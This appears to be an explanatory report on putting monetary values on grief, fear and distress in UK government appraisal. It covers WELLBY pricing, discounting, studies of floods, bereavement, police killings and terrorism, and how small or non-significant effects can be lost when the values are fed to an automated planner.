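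People with no health problems report an average of about 8. The bottom of the range is much less certain. A small British study found that people became indifferent between living and dying at a score of about 2. The Treasury thought this was probably too high, because more people report a score of 2 or below than take their own lives, and it settled on 1. A healthy year, valued at £70,158, is then worth seven WELLBYs, so each WELLBY is worth £10,023. If the Treasury had used 2, each would have been worth £11,693.

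The upper estimate comes from the effect of income on life satisfaction. Extra money matters less to people who already have a lot, so researchers usually relate satisfaction to the logarithm of income:

life satisfaction = a + β ln(income) + other factors

Here β measures how strongly income affects satisfaction. At an income of M, an extra pound adds about β/M points, so one point costs about M/β pounds. The Treasury used average earnings of £30,673 and a β of 1.96, from a study by the economist Daniel Fujiwara, to get £15,649. It rounded the two estimates to £10,000 and £16,000 and took the midpoint. A third study supports the lower end, finding that a loss of about £9,000 lowered life satisfaction by one point for a year, which implies a WELLBY of £10,246 in 2019 prices.

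Analysts give a WELLBY the same monetary value whatever the person's income. A planner that used house prices to value noise would tend to send aircraft over poor districts, where the same annoyance takes fewer pounds off a home. With a single value per WELLBY, an equal loss of satisfaction counts equally in rich and poor districts.

### How much depends on the effect of income

An older method of wellbeing valuation calculates compensation directly from the income equation. It asks how much extra income would bring someone's life satisfaction back to where it was before the harm:

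compensation = M × [exp(loss / β) − 1]

With the same values of M and β, a loss of 0.1 points needs £1,606 of compensation, while a loss of one point needs £20,417, nearly 13 times as much. The compensation grows faster than the loss because each additional pound adds less satisfaction than the one before.

The older method puts a higher cost on a drop of 0.7 points for one person than on a drop of 0.1 for each of seven people. MacLennan and Stead saw this as a drawback for public decisions because they doubted that it matched the government's aims or society's preferences. A fixed price per WELLBY gives £9,100 in both cases. The two methods give similar figures for small changes, and the Treasury now suggests the older one only as a sensitivity test for changes above about half a point.

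The value of β matters much more. MacLennan and Stead considered estimates from 0.35 to 1.96. They report that 0.35 to 0.50 is regarded as the most robust range for the long-run effect of income, citing research on lottery winners. If money has such a weak effect on satisfaction, it takes a lot of it to make up for a lost point. At a β of 0.35, a WELLBY is worth around £80,000, six times the Treasury's figure.

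That would make a one-point drop for a year worse than losing a year of healthy life, which the government values at about £70,000. MacLennan and Stead called the result implausibly high given the government's existing values. They also questioned whether studies of large lottery wins measure the same thing as willingness to pay. But the contradiction could equally mean the official value of a life year is too low. They preferred the fixed price mainly because it matched other government figures, and acknowledged it might be conservative.

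The official range of £10,000 to £16,000 therefore understates the uncertainty, and an error of this size could easily change a plan. In the earlier clinic example, the best plan closed 50 clinics and caused £25 million of distress. If an analyst had reached that figure using £13,000 per WELLBY when the right price was £80,000, the distress would have cost about £154 million, and the best plan would have been to close about eight clinics.

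### Updating the price, and the 2026 change to discounting

The £13,000 is in 2019 prices, so the current equivalent is higher. To update it, HM Treasury multiplies it by the ratio of current prices to 2019 prices, and by the same ratio for real GDP per person raised to the power of 1.3. If prices had risen by 25% and real GDP per person by 2%, a WELLBY would be worth about £16,700. The power of 1.3 reflects the fact that extra money is worth less to people as they get richer. The Treasury would also have to review the figure if it changed the official value of a life year, because the lower estimate depends on that value.

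Discounting reduces the value given to later distress. Under the 2021 guidance, analysts discount future changes in wellbeing at 1.5% a year, compared with the 3.5% that then applied to most costs and benefits. Part of the standard rate reflects the expectation that people will be richer in future and so gain less from an extra pound. That argument doesn't apply to a point of life satisfaction, which should matter as much to a rich person as to a poor one.

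In June 2026, an independent review, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), recommended a discount rate of 3% for almost all projects, with no separate rate for health. Analysts would convert each year's health effects into money, letting their value rise as incomes grow, and then discount them like everything else. Freeman and Groom noted that if the value of health rises by 2% a year, this makes no material difference compared with existing practice, since subtracting 2% growth from a 3.5% discount rate leaves about 1.5%.

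The government has since cut the headline rate to 3%, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. On 28 October 2026, HM Treasury updated *The Green Book* (2013) to include the new approach to discounting, so the 1.5% rate may no longer apply to WELLBYs.

The discount rate and the growth in a WELLBY's price both matter for slow harms such as grief. At a discount rate of 1.5%, a WELLBY lost 20 years from now counts as about £9,700 today. At 3%, it counts as £7,200 if its price stays fixed, but £10,700 if the price rises by 2% a year. A planner that adopted the new 3% rate but left out the price growth would undervalue distress in 20 years' time by about a third.

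### The Anglian Water flooding study

HM Treasury illustrates the method with research that Anglian Water, a water company in the east of England, commissioned for a review of its prices. The researchers combined answers from the Annual Population Survey, a large national survey, with records of floods affecting the company's customers. They used regression to compare the life satisfaction of customers who had and had not experienced a flood. An accompanying table also gives values from a stated preference survey.

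| Type of flood | Change in life satisfaction | Duration | Wellbeing valuation per property | Stated preference per property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water inside the home | −0.273 | 3 months | £42,172 | £32,869 |
| Sewage inside the home | −0.508 | 6 months | £145,220 | £101,500 |
| Sewage outside the home | −0.041 | Not given | £16,375 | £7,200 |

Both methods rank the floods in the same order, which is reassuring. But wellbeing valuation gives higher figures throughout, by 28% for water inside the home, 43% for sewage inside and 127% for sewage outside.

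The Treasury attributes the gap to the fact that the wellbeing figures describe floods that had happened, while the stated preference survey asked customers about reducing the risk of a flood that might never come. This may justify scaling down the wellbeing figures, which assume that the flood is certain. A planner comparing flood defences would need to do so anyway, by multiplying the harm of a flood by the change in its probability. Part of the gap might also come from people underestimating how bad a flood would be, but these results can't separate the two explanations.

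The values per property are much larger than the basic formula would give. At £13,000 per WELLBY, a drop of 0.273 points for a full year is worth £3,549, and the figure in the table is about 12 times that. For the other two floods, the published values are 22 and 31 times the basic result. Household size can't fully explain the gap, because the multiple differs so much between types of flood. The Treasury refers to further steps in Anglian Water's own paper, and anyone who wants to give these values to a planner should work through those steps first.

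The study also leaves some doubt about cause and effect, since the researchers concluded that factors missing from their data might have influenced the results. The Treasury still has more confidence in the study than in a simple comparison of survey answers, because the study could focus on particular places and times.

### Grief and adaptation

Bereavement is a clearer case than most emotional harms, since it has a date and a large effect. In *Death, Happiness, and the Calculation of Compensatory Damages*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2008) estimated how much different deaths affect the mental wellbeing of the bereaved. Losing a spouse had the largest effect, followed by losing a child and then a parent. They suggested that courts could use such estimates to set damages for emotional harm.

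How long the effect lasts matters as much as its initial size. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) used 20 years of German survey data to follow the same people before and after major events. They could not reject the hypothesis that people adapt completely to widowhood, meaning their satisfaction eventually returns to its earlier level, but they found little sign that men adapt to unemployment.

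Suppose a widow's life satisfaction falls by one point in the first year, 0.5 in the second and 0.2 in the third, and then recovers. Her loss is 1.7 WELLBYs, or £22,100 before discounting. A planner that ignored adaptation and applied the first year's effect for ten years would put the loss at £130,000, while one that counted only the first year would put it at £13,000. This invented example shows why a single estimate from just after a death isn't enough.

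Adaptation also raises an objection to the whole method. A widow whose life satisfaction has recovered may still grieve for her husband, and many people would say she has still lost something. The survey question covers life as a whole, so new friendships or a better job can raise her answer while the grief remains. A defender of wellbeing valuation can reply that the method is meant to measure how people's lives go after a loss, and that ignoring their recovery would exaggerate the harm. Both points seem right. A planner that uses life satisfaction will count only the part of grief that lowers people's overall view of their lives, so anyone who thinks the rest matters needs another term in the objective.

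HM Treasury notes that people adapt little to things that regularly draw their attention, and cites research in which they failed to get used to noise or disagreeable working conditions. A lasting nuisance may therefore do more harm than its first effect suggests. Twenty years of aircraft noise at −0.147 points comes to a loss of 2.94 WELLBYs per person, more than the widow's loss in the example above.

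### Whether a seven means the same to everyone

Adding up life satisfaction scores requires two assumptions, which HM Treasury acknowledges. A move from 3 to 4 must represent the same improvement as a move from 7 to 8, and a one-point change must mean the same for everyone. Nobody can check either assumption directly.

The best-known attack on such scales is Bond and Lang's *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). To see the problem, suppose everyone in one village answers 6, while in another, half the residents answer 2 and half answer 9. The first village looks happier, because the second averages 5.5. But if the true level of the people who answer 9 is 15 on an evenly spaced scale, the second village averages 8.5 and comes out ahead, even though the answers and their order have not changed. Bond and Lang looked at nine prominent areas of happiness research and found that plausible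 changes to the scale could reverse the standard results.

In *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) replied indirectly by testing whether people's ratings of their feelings predicted what they did next, using about 700,000 observations from three countries. People who gave lower scores were more likely to leave their jobs, partners or neighbourhoods and to go to hospital. The relationship was fairly close to a straight line, so a one-point difference predicted a similar change in behaviour at different parts of the scale. MacLennan and Stead also cite research suggesting that people treat the steps on the scale as equal.

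This makes even spacing more plausible but doesn't prove it, because the chance of leaving a job might not rise in a straight line with unhappiness. Following the same people over time helps with the other assumption, because comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones removes the difference between people who always give low scores and people who always give high ones. It doesn't help if an event changes how someone uses the scale, as when a bereaved person starts to call an ordinary day a good one.

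The objection is more serious when a plan makes some people more satisfied and others less, because stretching the scale may reverse the overall result. Most plans that a planner compares are like this. If a plan makes everyone it affects less satisfied, stretching the scale can change the size of the harm but can't turn it into a benefit. Even when the direction of the effect is certain, though, converting it to money depends on the spacing between points on the scale.

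### Counting the same distress twice

The British government's estimates of the cost of crime already include victims' emotional suffering, measured in QALYs, so an analyst who adds the victims' loss of life satisfaction counts the same suffering twice. Wellbeing estimates for noise overlap in a similar way with the official British values, which already cover annoyance and disturbed sleep. HM Treasury therefore prefers the official values and allows the wellbeing estimate for aircraft noise only in a sensitivity test.

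Sometimes both figures belong in the total. The unemployment estimate in the earlier table comes from research that controlled for income, so it excludes the effect of lost wages, and an analyst can add that effect separately. The analyst needs to know what each study held constant, and a planner working from a list of values would not have this detail unless somebody recorded it.

Counting a wellbeing benefit for too long can also cause double counting. In a Treasury example, a youth programme raises wellbeing through volunteering and later helps some participants find work. The analyst counts the benefit of volunteering only while the programme runs, because part of any later improvement would come from having a job, which the appraisal includes separately.

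### Small, uncertain and passing effects

Wellbeing valuation works best when people's circumstances clearly change, such as after a flood or when aircraft start flying overhead every day. According to HM Treasury, it is less suitable when an effect is marginal and probabilistic, such as a slight improvement in road safety, because the change is unlikely to register in anyone's life satisfaction. It is also poorly suited to one-off experiences and to changes so new that no survey or trial has covered anything like them. Many diffuse emotional harms have at least one of these features.

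Analysts can account for some uncertain harms by estimating the harm from an event separately from its probability. A planner that allocates police patrols could multiply the loss from a bereavement by the expected number of bereaved people. This would capture the grief but leave out the fear of crime among people who never become victims or lose a relative. A small change in the risk of crime might affect their fear only slightly, and researchers would struggle to detect that effect in survey answers about life as a whole.

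Life satisfaction surveys may miss brief distress. Someone soaked by a passing car on Monday will probably give their usual answer on Friday. The false missile alert in Hawaii was far more frightening, but it was corrected after 38 minutes. Suppose it lowered people's life satisfaction by five points for that time. The loss would be £4.70 per person, or about £6.6 million if it affected all of Hawaii's roughly 1.4 million residents. However, the five points are a guess, and the life satisfaction question was not designed to measure half an hour of terror.

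Questions about momentary feelings suit short episodes better. The Office for National Statistics already asks one, "Overall, how anxious did you feel yesterday?" But the Treasury's 2021 guidance doesn't recommend a monetary value for changes in such answers, so an analyst can measure the anxiety but not add it to the total.

Evidence is especially likely to be lacking for effects on third parties. The Treasury's youth programme has 10,000 participants, of whom 40% complete it and gain a benefit valued at £5,200 each, or £20.8 million in total. Their families would probably benefit too. An Australian study found that when one person's mental health improved, 15% of the effect spread within the family, but there was no comparable British evidence for parents. The appraisal therefore describes the benefit to between 2,000 and 10,000 relatives in words and gives it no monetary value. If the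 15% applied here, each relative would gain 0.06 points for a year, and the total would be between £1.6 million and £7.8 million.

When an effect is real but nobody can price it, the Treasury suggests calculating a switching value, which is how large the effect would have to be to change the best option. In one example, adding a path for walkers and cyclists to a flood barrier costs an extra £1.2 million over 20 years and makes the area easier to use for at least 20,000 people. That is £60 per person, or £3 a year without discounting. At £13,000 per WELLBY, the path is worth building if it raises their life satisfaction by about 0.0002 points on average. No ordinary survey could detect such a change, but officials can still judge whether the path would be worth £3 a year to people nearby.

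## How far distress spreads and why small effects go undetected

A switching value depends on how many people a plan affects. For grief and fear, that number can be many times the number of direct victims. Researchers have tried to estimate it after pandemic deaths, police killings, terrorist attacks and ordinary crime. Most of the people they count are affected only slightly, so the harm is hard to distinguish from chance even in a very large survey.

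### The people bereaved by each death

*Tracking the reach of COVID-19 kin loss with a bereavement multiplier* (Verdery, Smith-Greenaway and colleagues, 2020) estimates how many Americans lose a close relative for each death from COVID-19. American surveys rarely ask people about all their living relatives, so the team used a simulated population whose members marry, have children and die at realistic rates. They infected 20% of it at random, applied death rates by age from Wuhan, and counted everyone who had lost a grandparent, parent, sibling, spouse or child. The median result was 8.91 bereaved people per death, and 95% of the results fell between 7.89 and 9.87. Infecting 10% or 40% of the population hardly changed the figure, and using Italian death rates instead gave 8.6.

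The multiplier is stable partly because COVID-19 mostly kills older people, whatever the size of the outbreak. Homicide victims are typically younger and less likely to have grandchildren, so a planner that allocates police patrols shouldn't use the same multiplier.

The result also depends on who counts as bereaved. *General practitioner consultations for mental health reasons prior to and following bereavement* reports that 8,685 suicides in Norway left 25,580 partners, parents, children and siblings whom researchers could identify in national registers, or 2.9 per death. That count excludes grandchildren, and without them the American figure would be just under five. *Posttraumatic Growth Among Siblings Bereaved by a Drug-Related Death* cites an estimate of 10 to 15 bereaved people per drug death, in a passage about both family and friends. Counting everyone who knows someone who died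 of an overdose would include more than 40% of Americans, according to RAND's *42% of Americans Know Someone Who Died of Overdose* (2025), but many of them may have barely known the person.

A planner also needs to know how much wellbeing each bereaved person loses. The table below combines the medians from Verdery and colleagues with invented losses. It assumes that bereaved spouses and parents each lose 1.7 WELLBYs, as in the earlier example of a widow, and that everyone else loses less.

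| Relative who died | People bereaved per death | Assumed loss per person (WELLBYs) | Total loss (WELLBYs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | 4.01 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Parent | 2.15 | 0.5 | 1.08 |
| Sibling | 2.04 | 0.5 | 1.02 |
| Spouse | 0.46 | 1.7 | 0.78 |
| Child | 0.20 | 1.7 | 0.34 |

On these assumptions, the survivors together lose about 3.6 WELLBYs per death, valued at £47,000. A planner that assumed all 8.91 people lost as much as the widow would value the loss at £197,000, more than four times as much.

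Even the lower figure may overstate what a plan can prevent, because everyone dies eventually. Saving a frail grandfather may delay his family's grief by only a few years, whereas saving a child usually spares the parents that loss. A better measure is therefore the difference between how many people would be bereaved with and without the plan. *Adverse mortality trends have increased the number bereaved in the United States* (2025) makes a similar comparison for national death rates. If those rates had kept falling as they did from 2000 to 2009, about 2.7 million fewer people would have lost a close relative between 2010 and 2019. In 2021 alone, the difference was about 3.2 million people, a quarter of everyone bereaved that year.

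### Police killings and people in the same state

Distress can also spread to people who never met the victim. In *Police killings and their spillover effects* (2018), Bor, Venkataramani and colleagues studied 103,710 Black Americans who answered a national telephone survey between 2013 and 2015. Respondents said on how many of the past 30 days their mental health had been "not good". The researchers matched each answer to the number of unarmed Black people killed by police in the same state during the previous three months. They compared people interviewed soon after a killing with others in the same state interviewed at other times, allowing for seasonal patterns and national trends.

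Each killing was associated with 0.14 extra days of poor mental health a month (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.22), an increase of about 3% on the average of 4.1 days. The researchers found no effect on people interviewed before a killing, which counts against the idea that something else in the state was already making people unhappy. They also found no effect on white respondents, or on Black respondents after police killed armed Black people.

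Bor and colleagues estimated a national total by multiplying 0.14 days by three months, four killings a year and 33 million people. This gave 55 million days of poor mental health a year, with a range of 27 million to 87 million. Their estimate for diabetes among Black Americans was 75 million days.

Nix and Lozada (2021), in *Police killings of unarmed Black Americans*, disputed how the original study had classified 91 of the 303 deaths it counted as police killings of unarmed Black people. According to Nix's online summary, *New preprint*, 52 of these were not intentional killings by on-duty officers. Another 13 people had a weapon or were struggling for an officer's gun, and 26 had a toy gun or an object that might have looked like a weapon. Correcting only the first two groups, 65 cases in total, made every estimate smaller and no longer statistically significant.

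In a 2020 reply to an earlier version of this critique, Bor and colleagues said the disagreement was over what "unarmed" means. They reran the analysis 128 times, once for every combination of seven disputed classes of death, and every estimate still pointed towards harm. All 128 analyses presumably drew on the same survey, so their agreement is weaker support than 128 independent results would be. Bor and colleagues answered a second reanalysis in *Reply to McCrain, Adams, Nix, and Del Pozo* (2024), where they argue that the new critics had introduced a bias of their own and cite several replications in other data. Some harm seems likely, but a planner shouldn't treat 55 million days as an established figure.

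### Terrorist attacks and fear of crime

The attacks of September 11, 2001 lowered wellbeing in the United Kingdom. *Destruction and distress* (Metcalfe, Powdthavee and Dolan, 2011) used a British household survey with many of its interviews in September. People interviewed after the attacks reported lower wellbeing than those interviewed before. The survey's schedule had nothing to do with the attacks, so the two groups should otherwise have been similar. A working-paper version used the cost of illness to value the effect at between £170 million and £380 million, or roughly £3 to £6 for each person in the United Kingdom.

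Shocks like this may fade quickly. *Communal bereavement and resilience in the aftermath of a terrorist event* uses surveys of more than 300,000 Americans from 2000 and 2001. Distress rose nationally after September 11, especially around New York, but the effect had largely gone within four weeks. *Beyond the headlines* (2026) examines every terrorist attack that caused casualties in Great Britain from 1992 to 2020. People living near an attack reported lower life satisfaction, particularly if it had happened in the month before their interview. If the effect lasts only a month, a planner that applied it to a whole year would exaggerate the loss about twelvefold.

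Fear of crime is more persistent because the threat never quite goes away. Dolan, Loomes and Peasgood (2005), in *Estimating the intangible victim costs of violent crime*, estimated how many QALYs victims lose. Dolan and Peasgood (2007), in *Estimating the Economic and Social Costs of the Fear of Crime*, extended the method to people who expect that they might become victims. Fear can damage these people's health or change what they do or how they see society. Dolan and Peasgood discussed ways of valuing all these losses but put a provisional monetary value only on the damage to health. Their estimate would therefore leave out the loss to someone who stays healthy but no longer goes out after dark.

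Official figures can leave out fear altogether. *Effect of Local Area Crime on Mental Health* (Dustmann and Fasani, 2016) reports that the Home Office put the cost of crime against individuals and households at £36.2 billion in 2003/04. About half of that was the physical and emotional impact on direct victims, but the estimate included nothing for fear among everyone else.

### How many people a survey needs

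Life satisfaction varies a lot from person to person for reasons that have nothing to do with any plan. If researchers compare two groups of people, the averages will differ a little by luck alone. The number of people they need in each group to detect a real difference is:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² σ² / δ²

Here δ is the true difference between the groups and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. Researchers set z₁ to 1.96 if they accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and z₂ to 0.84 if they want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, known as 80% power.

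If the standard deviation is 2 points and a plan lowers life satisfaction by 0.02 points, the formula gives 2 × 2.8² × 2² / 0.02², or about 157,000 people in each group. Yet if 5 million people each lose 0.02 points for a year, the total loss is 100,000 WELLBYs, worth £1.3 billion at £13,000 each. Whether to add up losses this small is an ethical question, but an analyst who wants to do so first needs an estimate of the loss per person.

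| Loss per person (points) | People needed in each group | Total loss if 5 million people are affected for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,570 | £13 billion |
| 0.1 | 6,280 | £6.5 billion |
| 0.02 | 157,000 | £1.3 billion |
| 0.002 | 15.7 million | £130 million |

Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a loss one-tenth the size takes a sample 100 times as large. For the loss in the last row, the survey would need more people in each group than the plan affects. To detect the flood-barrier path's break-even benefit of about 0.0002 points, it would need almost 1.6 billion people in each group.

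Real studies usually need more people than the formula suggests. In the police study, the standard deviation was 8.4 days, so detecting a difference of 0.14 days would take about 56,500 people in each group according to the formula. The sample of 103,710 was close to the required total. But people interviewed in the same state at the same time had lived through the same killings and any other local events that affected their mood, so their answers were not fully independent. When Bor and colleagues compared people exposed to at least one killing with people exposed to none, the published margin of error was 0.32 days, roughly three times the 0.11 or so expected if all the respondents had been independent.

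### How "not significant" becomes zero

Suppose researchers survey 10,000 people affected by a plan and 10,000 others, and find that the first group is 0.02 points less satisfied on average. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.075 points to a gain of 0.035. Because the interval includes zero, the researchers report no statistically significant effect. An analyst then leaves the effect out of the planner's table of values, and the planner treats the missing value as zero.

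The survey gave no reason to prefer an estimate of zero to a loss of 0.02 points. Scaled up to 5 million people, its results are compatible with anything from a loss of £4.9 billion to a benefit of £2.3 billion. Even if the true loss is 0.02 points, a survey of this size will fail to detect it about nine times in ten. An analyst who keeps only statistically significant results will therefore leave out most small harms, however many people bear them.

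A planner that dropped non-significant results would count 55 million days of poor mental health a year from the police study's original estimate, but none after the corrections by Nix and Lozada. The corrections made the estimates smaller and less certain, which is a reason to lower the figure and widen its range.

### When multiplication magnifies noise

Keeping every estimate creates the opposite problem, because multiplying by millions of people enlarges errors as much as real effects. If a change in a survey's wording lowers the average answer by 0.02 points, a planner could record a £1.3 billion loss that never happened. A larger sample doesn't correct this error, and may make it more convincing because it becomes statistically significant.

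Mishra and Coleman (2026), in *Silent echoes*, linked public mass shootings in the United States to 1,094,147 usable survey responses. After a shooting, the share of adults who screened positive for anxiety was 0.59 percentage points higher, and the share for depression was 0.42 points higher. They estimated that this meant 2.27 million more anxious adults nationwide, which is puzzling because 0.59% of roughly 260 million American adults is about 1.5 million. Their detailed calculation is in a supplement, which is worth checking before using the larger figure.

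The number of respondents also makes the result look more precise than it is. The survey had 20 waves, 11 of which followed a shooting. Everyone in a wave had the same exposure, so the comparison is between 11 national averages and nine others, as Mishra and Coleman acknowledge. If unrelated events typically moved the anxiety rate by one percentage point from wave to wave, differences of about 0.45 points between the two sets would be common by chance, and 0.59 would be unremarkable. More respondents per wave wouldn't help much. The researchers adjusted for a steady trend over time, but that doesn't account for a month that was bad for other reasons.

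Some of the study's evidence is harder to explain as chance. Anxiety and depression rose more in states closer to the 2022 shooting at Robb Elementary School in Texas. But across all the shootings, distance made no significant difference. The study gives much stronger support to the idea that distress spreads beyond the towns where shootings happen than to any particular national total.

In *Police killings of unarmed Black persons and suicides among Black youth*, Carney-Knisely, Griffin and colleagues (2024) compared monthly counts of police killings with suicides among Black Americans under 25 over seven years. For each additional killing, they estimated 0.16 more suicides in the same month, 0.70 fewer one month later, 0.54 fewer after two months and 0.95 more after three. Only the three-month estimate was statistically significant. They multiplied it by 281 killings to get a crude estimate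 of 267 additional suicides.

Adding up all four estimates before multiplying gives about 37 fewer suicides. That total is no more credible than 267, but it shows how much the result depends on counting only the significant month. If killings had no effect, four independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time. The link may be real, since a separate test using highly publicised killings also showed an increase after three months, but 267 is still a poor input for a planner.

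Counting only significant results sets most small harms to zero and also exaggerates the rest. In the survey of 10,000 people per group, an estimate must reach about 0.055 points to be significant. If the true loss is 0.02, any significant estimate of harm will be at least about 2.8 times the true loss.

Noise is even more dangerous when a planner searches through many plans. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans that have no real effect on life satisfaction, each with an independent estimate from a survey of that size. By luck, the best-looking plan will typically appear to raise life satisfaction by about 0.09 points. If each plan covers 5 million people for a year, the planner will credit that plan with a nonexistent benefit of £6 billion and choose it for that reason.

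### What to enter instead of zero

Pooling studies is the most direct remedy for small samples. Sixteen independent surveys with 10,000 people per group contain about as much information as one with 160,000 per group, which is enough to detect a loss of 0.02 points. The pool needs to include unpublished studies, because journals may be less willing to print null results. Pooling can't remove an error that all the studies share, such as misclassification in police records they all use.

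If there is only one study, an analyst can enter its best estimate with a wide range. But the estimate should first move towards what similar plans have usually done, and a noisy study should move further:

adjusted estimate = study's estimate × τ² / (τ² + s²)

This version assumes that similar plans have no effect on average. τ is how much their true effects typically vary, and s is the study's standard error, the typical size of its chance error. In the survey of 10,000 people per group, s is about 0.028. If τ is 0.02, the formula keeps one-third of the estimated loss, so the planner would record a loss of about £430 million rather than zero or £1.3 billion. The same adjustment reduces the luckiest plan's apparent benefit from £6 billion to £2 billion. If τ were near zero, the planner would ignore almost all of that benefit.

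The weakness of this method is that someone has to choose τ, and there may be few similar plans to learn from. An analyst can try several values of τ and see whether the best plan changes. If it does, a better study may be worth paying for. Otherwise, the uncertainty about τ hardly matters for that decision.

Natural experiments can help with both bias and sample size if a survey is already running when an event occurs. Suppose an attack lowers life satisfaction by 0.26 points for four weeks. Over a year, the average drop is only 0.02 points. Researchers who spread their interviews over the whole year would need 157,000 people in each group to detect it, but they would need only about 930 if they interviewed everyone during those four weeks. The British survey's September interviews allowed this kind of comparison in 2001. The method is less useful for a harm that builds up slowly, such as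 worry about a clinic that might close, because it has no clear before and after.

Questions about momentary mood can also reduce the sample needed to detect brief distress. If a fright raised people's answers about yesterday's anxiety by 0.3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 3, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group. But they would have to ask at the right time, and the answers would still have no official monetary value.

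## How government impact assessments treat grief, fear and distress

Estimates of distress usually reach government decision-makers through impact assessments, in which officials set out the expected costs and benefits of a law, rule or project. British assessments from 2025 and 2026 give some kinds of distress a monetary value and describe others only in words. An AI planner that takes its values from these documents will count only the distress that officials priced.

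### The Green Book's two categories

British departments must follow the UK government's Green Book when they propose significant public spending, and they should also use it to appraise regulations. The February 2026 edition, *The Green Book (2026)*, divides costs and benefits into monetisable effects, which analysts can express in pounds and add together, and unmonetisable effects, which they can describe only in words or in other units, such as the number of people affected. Analysts should monetise effects where possible.

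Officials consider both categories when they judge value for money, the Green Book's test of whether an option makes the best use of public resources. They also consider whether the option meets its objectives, how it affects the public finances, who gains and loses, and how uncertain the results are. They first rank the options by their monetary totals, but the Green Book states that this ranking is not enough to make a decision. A summary table then shows ministers the unmonetisable effects beside the monetary totals.

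The Green Book gives no rule for weighing effects described in words against effects valued in money. Two ministers could read the same table, choose different options and both follow the guidance. People can work with that, but an AI planner needs some rule for combining the two kinds of effect. If its designers give it only the monetary total, they leave out effects that officials are supposed to consider under the guidance.

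In social cost-effectiveness analysis, analysts price the costs but leave the benefit in its own units. Suppose one bereavement service costs £2 million and supports 10,000 people, while another costs £1.5 million and supports 6,000. The first costs £200 per person and the second £250, so the first is better value if both help people equally. A planner could rank the services this way without a price for grief. But it couldn't tell from this calculation whether either service is worth having, or whether the money would do more good in road safety.

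The word "unmonetisable" also obscures why an effect has no price, which matters to anyone building a planner. Some effects have no price because analysts believe no sum could represent them. Others have none because nobody had the data or the time, and the Green Book tells officials to match their effort to the size of the proposal. Departments' own assessments often use the looser term "non-monetised", which covers both. More research could supply an estimate where data or time was lacking, but where analysts believe no sum could represent the effect, a person has to decide how much it matters.

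### The price of crime, and where it stops

The Home Office has put a price on victims' suffering for more than 20 years. Its latest report on this, *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020* (Haslam, Acres and colleagues, 2026), estimates that crimes against individuals cost England and Wales £60.8 billion that year. Physical and emotional harm to victims makes up £28.7 billion of this, or 47%. That is nearly four times the value of the property that offenders stole or damaged.

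For each type of crime, the analysts calculate the average cost of every kind of injury with one formula:

average cost = likelihood × loss of quality of life × duration in years × £70,000

The likelihood is the share of victims who suffer that injury, taken mostly from a national survey of 33,735 adults and 2,398 children. The loss of quality of life runs from zero for full health to 100% for death. The last figure is the official value of a QALY. Adding the results for all the injuries gives the average harm from one crime.

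| Emotional harm | Loss of quality of life | Assumed duration | Cost per person who suffers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, after any crime | 3.0% | 15 months | £2,620 |
| Depression, after a non-violent crime | 14.5% | 2 months | £1,700 |
| Depression, after a violent crime | 14.5% | 1 year | £10,150 |
| Anxiety or panic attacks, after a non-violent crime | 13.3% | 2 months | £1,550 |
| Anxiety or panic attacks, after a violent crime | 13.3% | 3 years | £27,520 |

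If 30% of burglary victims were left with lasting fear, for example, that would add £786 to the average cost of a burglary. The published figure for all physical and emotional harm from a burglary is £1,420.

The value given to an emotional harm depends heavily on how long it is assumed to last. In this model, anxiety is equally severe after any crime, but the analysts value it almost 18 times as highly after a violent crime because they expect it to last three years. Most of the durations come from 2005 research on violent crime by Dolan and colleagues. For non-violent crimes, the Home Office once asked victims how much money would make up for what they had suffered. Haslam and colleagues consider that approach open to bias, because people may be unable to put a value on long-term emotional effects.

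Small harms add up in these figures. A fraud causes physical and emotional harm worth only £360 on average, but there were 3.7 million frauds, so the total is £1.3 billion. The Home Office applies no minimum like the one that excluded aircraft noise from the analysis in Phoenix. It leaves out brief reactions such as shock because it lacks data on them, and it expects their effect to be small.

The formula covers only victims. Haslam and colleagues say they lacked the evidence to estimate the cost of the fear that victims' relatives feel. The gap is clearest for homicide, where their estimate of £3.35 million per death includes £2.25 million for the years the victim would have lived but nothing for the family's grief.

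Suppose a homicide leaves five close relatives, and each loses 1.7 WELLBYs, as the widow did in the earlier example. Counting their combined loss, valued at £110,500, would raise the cost of a homicide by about 3%. Grief after a murder may well be several times worse than this assumes. Even so, leaving it out would seldom change a planner's choice between preventing homicides and preventing burglaries, since a homicide already costs over 400 times as much as a burglary.

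Fear among people who are never victims could be a bigger omission. The Home Office counts the £2.5 billion that individuals spend on alarms and other protection, but not precautions such as taking a taxi home. If fear of crime lowered life satisfaction by 0.01 points for each of the roughly 47 million adults in England and Wales, the loss would be about £6.1 billion a year, a tenth of the published total. Researchers would need almost 630,000 people in each group they compared to detect a drop that small. An analyst could not simply add this loss to the published total, because some of those adults are victims whose fear is already counted.

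A planner can also misuse the prices that do exist. The Home Office prices apply to all crimes, including those that nobody reports. Haslam and colleagues estimate that about two robberies happen for each one the police record, and that 18 sexual offences other than rape happen for each one recorded. A planner that multiplied the prices by the number of recorded crimes would miss about half the harm from robbery and over nine-tenths of the harm from those sexual offences.

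### Bereavement leave and its switching value

The Home Office can put a monetary value on crime victims' distress partly because it has refined its method over several editions. Officials had no such history to draw on when they wrote the Department for Business and Trade's *Options Assessment for New Rights to Unpaid Bereavement leave including Pregnancy Loss* (2025), although the whole purpose of the policy it assesses is to help grieving people. The policy gives employees, from their first day in a job, at least a week of unpaid leave after the death of a loved one or the loss of a pregnancy.

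Officials modelled a narrower version of the leave, with one week for immediate family, and a wider one, with two weeks and more relatives. They estimated that the leave would cost businesses between £40.4 million and £95.0 million a year. Almost all of this is the cost of rearranging work, at £232.45 for each week an employee is away. Employers would also face a one-off cost of £73.8 million, because a manager at each of 1.45 million firms would need an hour and a half to learn the rules.

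Up to 2.7 million employees a year would be eligible. The department expects a significant benefit to their wellbeing but gives no figure for it. In its scorecard, it rates the monetised effects as negative, the non-monetised effects as positive and the overall effect on welfare as uncertain.

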